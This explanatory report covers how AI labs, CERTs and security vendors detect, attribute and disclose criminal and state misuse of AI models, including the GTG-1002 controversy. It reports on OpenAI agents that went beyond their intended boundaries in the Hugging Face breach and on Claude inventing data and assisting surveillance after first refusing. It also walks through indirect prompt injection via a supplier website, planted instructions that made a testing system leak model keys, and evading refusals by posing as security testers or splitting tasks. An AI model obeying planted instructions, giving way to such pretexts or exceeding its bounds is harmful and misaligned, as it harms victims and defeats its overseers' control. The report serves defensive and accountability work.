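# Reporting the misuse of AI models: how governments, security firms and AI labs do it, and what is missing

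## What counts as AI misuse, and who is in a position to see it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm or break the law, including hacking, fraud, covert propaganda and work on weapons. Three kinds of organisation report it. AI labs develop the models, monitor how customers use them and ban accounts. National computer emergency response teams (CERTs) receive reports of cyberattacks and issue warnings. Security vendors sell cyber defence and publish findings from their products and investigations. Labs and vendors publish mostly through threat reports, which describe malicious activity they have found. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that no single actor can see every sign of harm from an AI system, which causes many of the problems in reporting.

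Suppose a criminal opens an account with a lab under a false name and uses the lab's coding agent, a chatbot that can also write and run programs, to break into a hospital. The criminal steals patient records, locks the hospital's files and demands a ransom. The hospital calls the national CERT and hires a security vendor to investigate.

### What each party sees

The lab has the account details, the prompts and the model's answers. How much these reveal about the hospital depends on how the criminal uses the model. If the criminal only asks for code and runs it elsewhere, the lab has the code but doesn't know where it was used. If an AI agent runs commands inside the hospital's network, it has to send the result of each command back to the model to get the next one. Those results, including the names of the hospital's machines, pass through the lab's systems.

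The first pattern seems to be more common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the lab that makes Claude, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 54 had used it to move through a network they had already entered. In most of the cyber cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by contrast, the AI carried out or directed the operation, and investigators could count victims. One French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. But Anthropic chose those cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse.

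A lab sees less of fraud and propaganda. Anthropic writes that its visibility into an influence operation "ends once it's live", and it relies on outside research to learn what happened to the content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, whose operators seemed to be working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. The main evidence for those figures was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify it.

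A lab can also misidentify who is misusing its model. Programs access a model with an API key, a kind of password tied to a paying customer. When a criminal steals a key, the criminal's activity appears under the customer's name. Anthropic described a hacktivist who did this for a month.

The CERT learns of the attack only if the hospital reports it. The report may cover when the break-in began, which systems went down and what the ransom note demanded, but these details may not show that a model chose the commands. The security vendor has the malicious files and the network traffic, and can compare them with what it finds at other customers, but this evidence may not show a model's involvement either. In the ransomware case behind Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker told the vendor's responders during negotiations that frontier AI models had done the work. The attacker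 had reason to exaggerate in order to seem more threatening. Unit 42 also found that the intrusion packed weeks of work into a far shorter time, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it.

Security vendors occasionally get the prompts too, usually because the attacker was careless. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco's Talos group studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes a case in which a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies. Researchers recovered 1,088 prompts from the attacker's servers, along with the 5,317 commands that AI had executed in response. The operator used Anthropic's Claude Code for the intrusion and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data, which included patient files, then fed the analysis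 into new Claude sessions. The attacker's servers held records of both models' use, while each lab's own records could cover only the use of its own model.

A criminal who downloads a model and runs it on a private computer has no account for any lab to inspect. Such use is discovered only if traces of it reach a victim or a collection of malware samples, or if someone reveals it. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit a large Chinese operation's status reports, which is how OpenAI learned that the operation was running models locally.

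The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that within a year attackers would run their models locally, where the labs could not see them. But Anthropic was still disrupting operations on its own service in August 2026, some by suspected state groups. Labs cannot count the attackers who have stopped using their models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, suspects that the more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models to avoid monitoring. If so, the labs' cases disproportionately involve attackers who are careless, or who need the strongest models badly enough to risk detection.

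### Incidents, near misses, hazards, vulnerabilities and flaws

The terms for these events come from several professions, which do not agree on them. The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. As *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes it, an incident is an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Because the definition includes "use", the hospital's case can count even if nothing in the coding agent broke.

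*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering, defines a near miss as an event that causes no loss but could have done so under different conditions. The hospital has a near miss if its defences stop the agent at the last step. The paper defines a hazard as a state of affairs that can lead to an incident. A coding agent that will help anyone who claims to be a security tester is a hazard in this sense. The OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so an event that the paper calls a near miss can be a hazard under the OECD's definition.

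The meaning of "vulnerability" also varies. The safety engineers' glossary treats it as the security term for a hazard. Security people usually use it more narrowly, for a weakness in a particular system that an attacker can exploit. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that such weaknesses often receive a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A flaw is any defect, whether or not an attacker can use it.

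Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. Deliberate misuse doesn't fit neatly into either category. In the hospital's case there is a malicious outsider, but the harm falls on a third party rather than the agent.

Misuse can also happen without any incident. Guru and colleagues consider an attacker who builds working malware with Claude and, as far as anyone knows, never deploys it. A traditional risk formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so an impact of zero makes the whole score zero. They instead add the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the impact, which keeps the score above zero. A lab may therefore report a case as serious even though no CERT will ever hear about it, because there is no victim to contact one. Sidhu and colleagues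 found a similar difference between the EU's AI Act, which defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection that also accepts "near harm".

### Where misuse ends and a control incident begins

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguished what people do with AI agents from what agents do unprompted. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, uses the term "SI control incident" for the latter. SI stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's current term for AI.

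The definition requires one or more agents to take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or maintain human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The actions don't have to harm an outside party.

The hospital break-in is misuse and falls outside the definition because the attacker directed the agent. The agencies distinguish a control incident, which starts from an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, which happens to a computer system or the information in it. In the hospital's case, the attacker uses the AI as a tool against the hospital. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a host for AI models, counts as a control incident because OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their intended boundaries.

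Two related terms are easy to confuse with "control incident". NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses "SI incident" far more broadly, for attacks on AI systems and for harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. "Loss of control" is far narrower. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. By contrast, an operator may end a control incident in minutes by switching the agent off.

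The distinction is harder to apply when an attacker hijacks someone else's agent. Suppose the hospital runs an agent that reads suppliers' websites and places orders, and a criminal plants an instruction on one of those sites to send out patient data. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Nobody at the hospital asked for the transfer, so to the staff the agent seems to have acted alone. NIST, NSA and CISA say in a footnote that actions resulting from an adversarial prompt injection count as instructed and are not the primary cause of a control incident. The hijack is therefore misuse, committed by someone who has no account with the lab.

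In one such hijack, a Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over the keys it held for several labs' models. The rule is clear enough, but no one can apply it until someone finds the planted text. Before then, a hijack and a control incident can look identical, so the first report may well have the wrong label.

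Cases where an agent goes further than its criminal operator asked are even harder to classify. Suppose the hospital's attacker wanted only the patient records, but the agent also deleted the backups. Anthropic describes criminals who set a general goal and leave the specifics to the AI, which makes it difficult to say what they did or did not instruct. If a criminal set no limits, the second part of the definition isn't met either, because the agent had no limits to break. But some criminals do set limits. GTG-50020, for example, kept a scope file for each target. If an agent strayed outside such a file, the event would fit the federal wording and would be both a control incident and part of a crime.

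If a model does more damage than the criminal using it asked for, the attack is still misuse, because a person set out to do harm with the model. It makes sense to report the attack as misuse and record the model's overreach separately. Often nobody will be able to establish the overreach. A hospital, for example, may see from its logs that its backups are gone, but only someone with access to the prompts can tell whether the criminal asked for that.

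### Sharing, notifying, responding and publishing

People use "reporting" for several different activities. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI labs, separates three of them by purpose, timing and direction. This report uses "notification" for what the Forum calls incident reporting, meaning a report to a public authority. The Forum's scheme leaves out a fourth activity, publication.

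| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Direction | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Learning and prevention | Continuous | Among labs, security firms, researchers and governments, usually in confidence | The lab gives other labs the criminal's server addresses |
| Notification | Awareness and oversight | After the incident, within a set period | From the reporter to an authority | The hospital informs the CERT |
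| Incident response | Containment and repair | As soon as someone identifies the incident | Between internal teams and affected parties | The vendor shuts the attacker out and the lab bans the account |
| Publication | Making the case known | When the publisher chooses | To everyone | The lab describes the case in a threat report |

A single case can involve all four activities. After Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, it spent ten days banning accounts, warning affected organisations and coordinating with authorities, then made the campaign public in November 2025. The Forum warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations. Mixing up sharing and reporting in this way gives labs that fear such obligations a reason to share less.

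Reporters also use some common tools. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as a server address or the fingerprint of a malicious file, that others can use to find the same attacker. Attribution is a judgement about who was behind an operation. Careful reporters state how confident they are in it. OpenAI, for example, wrote that a scam "very likely originated in Cambodia". MITRE ATT&CK, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a public catalogue of attackers' techniques and malicious software, each with a standard name and number. T1587, for instance, is "Develop Capabilities". Guru and colleagues could match all 13,873 malicious actions in their data to the catalogue, but found no number for an AI agent that runs a whole attack by itself. STIX is a standard machine-readable language for exchanging such information, so that one organisation's software can load another's findings.

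Four questions apply to every reporter, whether lab, CERT or vendor.

- **How late is the report?** Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers operations that it disrupted as far back as December 2025, and another hospital could have used the warning sooner.
- **How much of it repeats what others have published?** One of the methods in that same report had already appeared in a Microsoft publication in July.
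- **Who claims to be first?** Anthropic believed its 2025 espionage case to be the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention, and anyone who wants to check such a claim needs dates and details from other reporters.
- **In what format does the information arrive?** A hospital's security software can load a list of server addresses in STIX, whereas someone has to copy the same addresses out of a picture by hand.

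## How AI labs find misuse and what they publish about it

In the hospital's case, the lab has the most revealing evidence, the criminal's prompts, but they are mixed in with everyone else's. The lab has to find the account, work out what its owner was doing and decide whom to tell. Anthropic and OpenAI have described parts of this process, mostly in passing, and outsiders can check only some of it.

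### Finding the account

Anthropic first uses classifiers, programs that recognise particular kinds of content, to flag suspicious activity, and its threat intelligence team then investigates. Guru and colleagues found their 832 accounts through automated safeguards and the team's own investigations. They don't say how many accounts the classifiers flag, how many of those turn out to be innocent or how many a person reviews. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can estimate how much misuse goes undetected.

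Two cases suggest that detection works better on long or blatant activity. An espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for an actor that abuses AI) told Claude that it worked for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that this story worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. An Iranian operator built spyware using free accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller tasks. The hospital's attacker might therefore escape notice by asking only for a few harmless-looking pieces of code.

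Some cases start with a tip. Anthropic says outsiders led it to two of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, and that it found the other seven itself. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic to a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic. OpenAI warned Anthropic about repeat offenders on ChatGPT, which led to an account that was mass-producing Kenyan political posts. Anthropic mostly doesn't explain what first drew its attention to the hacking cases.

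### Investigating and banning

Outsiders can retrace only a few investigations, including one into LKM Company, a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake local news sites. On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Investigators found that all the sites used the same hosting, which tied them to a single operator. Anthropic published the technical identifier that links the sites and a sample of their addresses, so other researchers can repeat this step. In most of the hacking cases, by contrast, the main evidence is the attacker's conversations with Claude, which only Anthropic can read.

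Anthropic also uses Claude to investigate misuse, and its staff relied on it extensively to analyse the data from GTG-1002. In the same report, Anthropic writes that Claude often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic doesn't explain how its investigators guarded against the same problem in their own analysis.

The lab then bans the accounts. In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses "disrupted" to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor, "which shut down the whole operation". Its own evidence suggests that the quoted claim is too strong. A ban reliably ends the use of particular accounts, but it may do little to the operation behind them. In one of those cases, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and it had already built a simulation toolkit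 that works offline. In a surveillance case, a consultant used Claude to design a phone interception platform for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so the ban stopped the design work but not the surveillance. A Bangladeshi who produced fake news rotated through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects whoever was behind the operation to try again.

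### Attribution and warnings

Labs often identify an operator because the operator is careless. Three Iranian propaganda workers hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for. OpenAI describes users who posed as employees of a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland and kept mainland office hours.

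Anthropic often states how confident it is about who was behind the misuse. It has high confidence that United Arab Emirates officials were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, and the operator's planning file named senior officials as the intended readers. It has only low confidence that the person who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. These ratings are useful, but readers see only a small part of the evidence and have little basis for disagreeing.

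Labs disclose even less about whom they warn. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It contacted authorities, industry partners and victims about break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it. It also told government authorities about an Iranian user compiling targeting handbooks on US naval forces. Anthropic doesn't name the authorities in any of these cases or describe what it gave them. It gives a rough date only for GTG-1002, where it made contact within ten days of detecting the attack in mid-September 2025. If the hospital's attacker appeared in such a report, the hospital could not tell whether the lab had tried to reach it.

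OpenAI is similarly brief. It says of the two scam cases in its February 2026 report that it is dedicated to collaborating with authorities. It was more specific by October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it shared information on both of that month's cases with the relevant authorities.

Outside sources partly confirm one of the February cases, in which scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier frauds. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued public alerts about the scammers. The FBI published its alert in August 2025, six months before OpenAI's report. The alert confirms that the scam existed, but it doesn't show that OpenAI told the FBI anything.

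Finding misuse and attributing it are the best documented of these steps, though only in some cases. Almost all the evidence for bans and warnings comes from the labs' own statements.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026, and an analysis by Guru and colleagues in June 2026. The September 2026 report is by far the broadest. It covers hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. It describes at least 30 cases, including nine influence operations, ten surveillance cases and six weapons cases.

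OpenAI publishes smaller reports more often. Its February 2026 report covers seven cases. In June it published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, on two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. In August it disclosed two more cases. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers the first, which involved scammers in the Cambodian town of Poipet, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the second. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation.

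| Report | Cases | What other defenders can search for | What it says about governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | One espionage campaign | Nothing | Anthropic notified "relevant authorities" |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | At least 30, in seven harm areas | Server addresses, web domains, account names and other traces, for many cases | Anthropic shared intelligence "where appropriate" |
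| OpenAI, February 2026 | Two scams, four influence operations and one approach to US officials and analysts | Names of fake firms and dating sites | OpenAI is committed to working with authorities |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Two influence operations | Names of a front organisation and a fake persona | OpenAI shared information on both cases |

OpenAI classed none of its seven February cases as hacking, but The Stack notes that its October 2025 report described attempts to build malware and matched the behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK. The cases a lab reports in a given month depend partly on which investigations its staff have finished and want to publish, so the lack of hacking cases in February doesn't mean hackers avoid ChatGPT.

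Both labs rate influence operations from one to six according to how far they spread, which makes these cases easier to compare than hacking cases. Anthropic rated the French network two and the Central African radio operation four. It gave the French network the lower rating because it found no sign that the articles had reached a real audience. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that OpenAI rated its October cases four and five, the first it considered high-impact.

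However, a high rating is a poor guide to how much the AI contributed. The Russian operators in the October report ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and Bot Mutiny reports that they used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's output was apparently original research by local employees, who seem not to have known that they were working for Russians. The operation was serious and its operators did misuse ChatGPT, but the operation might have gone much the same way without ChatGPT.

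Google and Microsoft develop AI models and also sell cyber defence, so they can combine what they learn from their own models with evidence from customers' networks. Much of what they publish resembles a security vendor's reports more than those of Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Why the published cases cannot give rates

Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". Notable cases suit a report meant to warn people about new threats, but readers can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. Six of the published cases involve weapons, which may reflect a surge in weapons work or just Anthropic's decision to investigate a new subject. The report also omits the number of routine bans, so there is no total to compare the cases with.

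Guru and colleagues' analysis comes closer to a statistical picture. For each of the 832 banned accounts, they summarized the activity, extracted the attacker's techniques from the summary and matched these to MITRE ATT&CK. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with an average of 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through a network they had already entered averaged 56.4, and this technique was the best marker of a high score. The number of techniques an account used did not predict its score well. The typical account used 16, and some low-risk accounts used more than 30.

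The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. If investigators get better at spotting break-ins in progress, more such accounts will enter the data even if attackers haven't changed.

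Another difficulty is that the 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity that year. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) explains that they are the ones with enough detail for a thorough assessment. The sample therefore probably leans towards heavy users, since an account that spent weeks on a break-in would qualify but one that asked for a single phishing email and then disappeared probably would not. Neither publication gives the total number of bans.

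The analysis also treats each account as one actor. Attackers often use several accounts, as the man with 29 did, so the 832 accounts may represent far fewer people. Guru and colleagues write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, but they don't publish how many accounts fall in each half of the year. Without those counts, their percentages show that the mix changed but not that the total rose.

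Guru and colleagues tested whether their score depended too heavily on one component, their judgement of an attacker's technical skill. When they removed it, the ranking of the accounts hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. This makes it unlikely that one doubtful component produced the ranking. The test doesn't show that a high score means real harm, and they say that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

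So the analysis can support a statement such as "most of the accounts in this sample used Claude to write malware", but the hospital can't use it to estimate its own chance of facing an attacker with an AI agent, or to find out whether Claude attracts more criminals than its competitors.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, published on 13 November 2025, drew the most criticism. Anthropic claimed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. It said Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing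 the results.

The main evidence that Claude acted independently was the speed and volume of its activity, which reached several operations per second. That rules out a person typing each command, but it isn't enough to calculate a figure of 80 or 90%, and Anthropic never explained what it had counted. The figure also seems to leave out the software framework that let Claude run the attacks. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built this framework and that it was the hardest part of the system. He called the operation the most autonomous misuse his team had seen but not "fully agentic", and thought the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

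Some of this was lost as the story spread. CyberScoop's article, which is otherwise careful about the human role, opens by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, whereas Anthropic had said that about 30 were targets.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". He concluded that defenders could not act on anything in it. The Stack quoted an offensive security specialist known as djnn, who listed what a threat report normally contains: web domains, file fingerprints, the addresses behind phishing emails, the attackers' tools and a mapping to MITRE ATT&CK. Anthropic had provided none of these. The Stack added that Anthropic did not name any of the open-source hacking tools that Claude used. Djnn also asked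 how a CERT was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its networks.

The Stack contrasted this with a report published a month earlier by the security firm Volexity. Volexity also concluded that a suspected Chinese group was using language models, but it published indicators and explained its reasoning, which relied on the group's nonsensical decisions, pace and variety of campaigns.

Beaumont's two points are slightly at odds. If existing products already detect the techniques, defenders don't need new indicators to block them. But an organisation would still need indicators to find out whether this group had been in its systems, and other researchers would need them to check Anthropic's account.

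In reply, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them to the public. If so, the most exposed organisations may have had the indicators they needed, but a hospital without such an agreement would not have. The reply also gave sceptics nothing to examine. Neither CyberScoop nor The Stack quotes anyone who received the indicators.

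Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but shared some of the concerns about transparency. She wrote that it was still unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools. She also wanted to know where the model had made things up, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. Prompts, code samples and records of failures would help defenders learn from the case. Her request goes further than Beaumont's, because a list of server addresses would not answer these questions.

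Other critics doubted that the story made sense. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they had private ones, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. Klein said the attribution rested on overlaps with earlier Chinese state operations and on targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was more evidence he could not reveal. Working hours are easy to fake, so the attribution depends mainly on the overlaps with earlier operations, and Anthropic has not published those overlaps.

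Almost seven months later, in June 2026, Guru and colleagues published part of what the critics wanted. They reported that GTG-1002 had used 30 techniques from 13 of the catalogue's 14 categories, and gave the catalogue numbers of some of them. They also said that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing. They did not publish the group's server addresses.

The critics were right that the November report was of little practical use to most defenders and that outsiders couldn't verify it, but they did not show that it was false. The report's claim that Claude ran large parts of real break-ins now looks much less surprising, since Anthropic has described several similar cases, including some carried out by lone criminals. But most of those cases come from the same company and rely on the same sort of private evidence.

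### How far the September 2026 report answers the critics

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives indicators for many of its cases. For the ShinyHunters affiliates, it lists the internet addresses they attacked from, where they stored stolen data and the identifiers of their Telegram groups. For the hacktivist who attacked European political parties, it lists addresses and domains. It also names malicious software used by a Russian espionage group. For the influence cases, it lists fake news sites, social media accounts and hosting details, and for one of the Iranian spyware cases, it describes traces to look for on infected computers. A hospital's security team could search its logs for many of these indicators.

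However, Anthropic does not publish technical indicators for every case. It lists none for GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. In some surveillance cases, what it labels as indicators are descriptions, such as the types of people targeted or the official jargon in the operators' documents. These may help another lab recognise similar prompts, but a company cannot use them to check its network.

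Attackers can replace a server address in minutes. Old addresses can still help an organisation discover a past break-in, but they are much less likely to help it stop the next one.

The September report clearly improves on the problem Beaumont raised, though not for GTG-1002 itself. It also partly answers Easterly's questions. Anthropic names some of the attack software, including PentAGI, a publicly available framework, and lists the reusable instructions that attackers wrote for their agents. It also separates operations in which a person directed each step from those that ran for hours or days with little supervision. But Anthropic still doesn't give readers the logs they would need to check those descriptions, and the report rarely compares what the attackers achieved with what they could have done using ordinary tools.

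### Marketing or disclosure

Some critics of the GTG-1002 report thought it was meant to promote Anthropic. One security consultant called it "90% Flex 10% Value". The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, and told an alarmed US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun also had an interest, because Meta was then giving away its own models for others to download and run.

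The charge has some merit. An account of hackers who need only a few minutes of human effort also shows how capable the model is. The November report ends by arguing that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense" and by advising security teams to experiment with AI. The September report notes early on that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which is relevant but also good publicity for those models.

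OpenAI has its own conflict of interest. Its June 2026 report describes accounts, probably Chinese, that wrote comments claiming that AI data centres raise families' electricity bills. OpenAI presents this as an attempt to manipulate a legitimate debate. But OpenAI depends on new data centres, and it gains if people associate opposition to them with Chinese propaganda. Its account of the campaign may be accurate, but it would be better if someone without a stake in the debate had confirmed it.

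However, the reports also describe product failures that marketing material would leave out and that may have put people in danger. Anthropic admits that Claude first refused but then produced guidance on suppressing dissent for a user linked to Chinese security services. The guidance named ten private citizens for "control". In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. Claude also did much of the engineering for the Malian platform, which left out a warrant check at the operator's request.

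Both labs also publish evidence suggesting that AI's power is limited. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Anthropic writes that most of the influence content it found drew little or no genuine engagement.

The labs give public-spirited reasons for publishing. Anthropic says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that sharing what OpenAI learns helps the industry and wider society identify and avoid threats. The labs may also want good publicity. Outsiders cannot measure how much each motive contributes, so it is more useful to judge a report by what readers can do with it. Anyone can look up the fake French-run news sites in Anthropic's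 sample, but readers cannot check its claim that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

Even if every lab were sincere, voluntary disclosure would show only the misuse that labs caught and were willing to discuss. Each published case also gives journalists and competitors something to criticise, as Anthropic found in November 2025. A lab that publishes nothing avoids this criticism, and customers and governments can't tell whether it has little misuse or isn't looking very hard.

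## How national CERTs and security vendors report AI-assisted attacks

CERTs and security vendors usually start from the damage, such as locked files or missing records, and work back towards an attacker who may or may not have used AI. In the last week of November 2026, cyber agencies in at least five countries warned that AI was making attacks faster. Their main concern was agentic offensive frameworks, programs that connect a language model to hacking tools so that AI agents can carry out stages of an attack. The best known is Artex, which appeared in August 2026 as a free tool for security testing.

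### How a CERT hears about an attack

Much of a CERT's information comes from victims. According to CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice proposing a new reporting form, federal agencies notify CISA of incidents in their own systems. Other organisations, including foreign companies and governments, report voluntarily or because a regulation or contract requires it. CISA accepts reports by web form, email or telephone, and based its cost estimates on 26,000 respondents a year.

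An American hospital doesn't currently have to report a cyber intrusion to CISA. Only federal civilian agencies must, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), though a pending rule would extend the duty to many operators of critical infrastructure. The FBI is trying to get more victims to report attacks. According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), FBI director Kash Patel said that a campaign called Countershift would "streamline reporting" so that intrusions reach people who can respond at once.

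Some governments find attacks themselves. The Canadian government said on 30 November that it had discovered agentic activity and might take some public websites offline while it installed security patches, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks in every corner of the world* (Otto, 2026). CERTs also learn from partner agencies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security contributed to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert that links to warnings from the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

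### Why a victim's evidence rarely shows the AI

If the hospital does report the break-in, its logs can show which accounts logged in, which programs ran and which files left the network. CISA says that agentic frameworks do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit, so the traces of an AI agent may look much like those of a person. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC likewise said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get.

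AI does change the pace of attacks. CISA advises defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that Canadian officials dealt with incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. But a criminal with ordinary scripts can also produce a burst of activity, so speed is little more than a reason to suspect an agent. Particular frameworks do leave recognisable traces, but attackers who use them can still blend in, Amazon executives told DiMolfetta (2026) in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time to react*. The hospital's investigators would need to know those traces and have kept the right logs.

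Some uses of AI happen entirely outside the victim's network. Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). If the group then used one of those exploits on the hospital, the logs might record the exploit but not the prompts.

A CERT's count of AI-assisted attacks therefore misses cases in which the AI left no trace, and it may include fast but conventional attacks now that every investigator has heard of Artex. Success rates are even less reliable. Switzerland's federal cyber security office (BACS) reported in *Cyberangriffe mit KI-Agenten* that every AI-agent attack it knew of had broken into the victim's systems. This may reflect which attacks get reported more than how capable the AI is, because an organisation that blocks an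 attack has much less reason to investigate it or call the government.

### CISA's revised incident form

CISA announced a new version of its online cyber incident form on 9 November 2026 to help it recognise when attacks on different organisations belong to one campaign, so that it can warn the next targets. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the main changes. Victims now state whether the incident involved malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques or an insider. They describe what they observed in terms from MITRE ATT&CK, so CISA's analysts can compare reports. CISA also removed duplicate questions.

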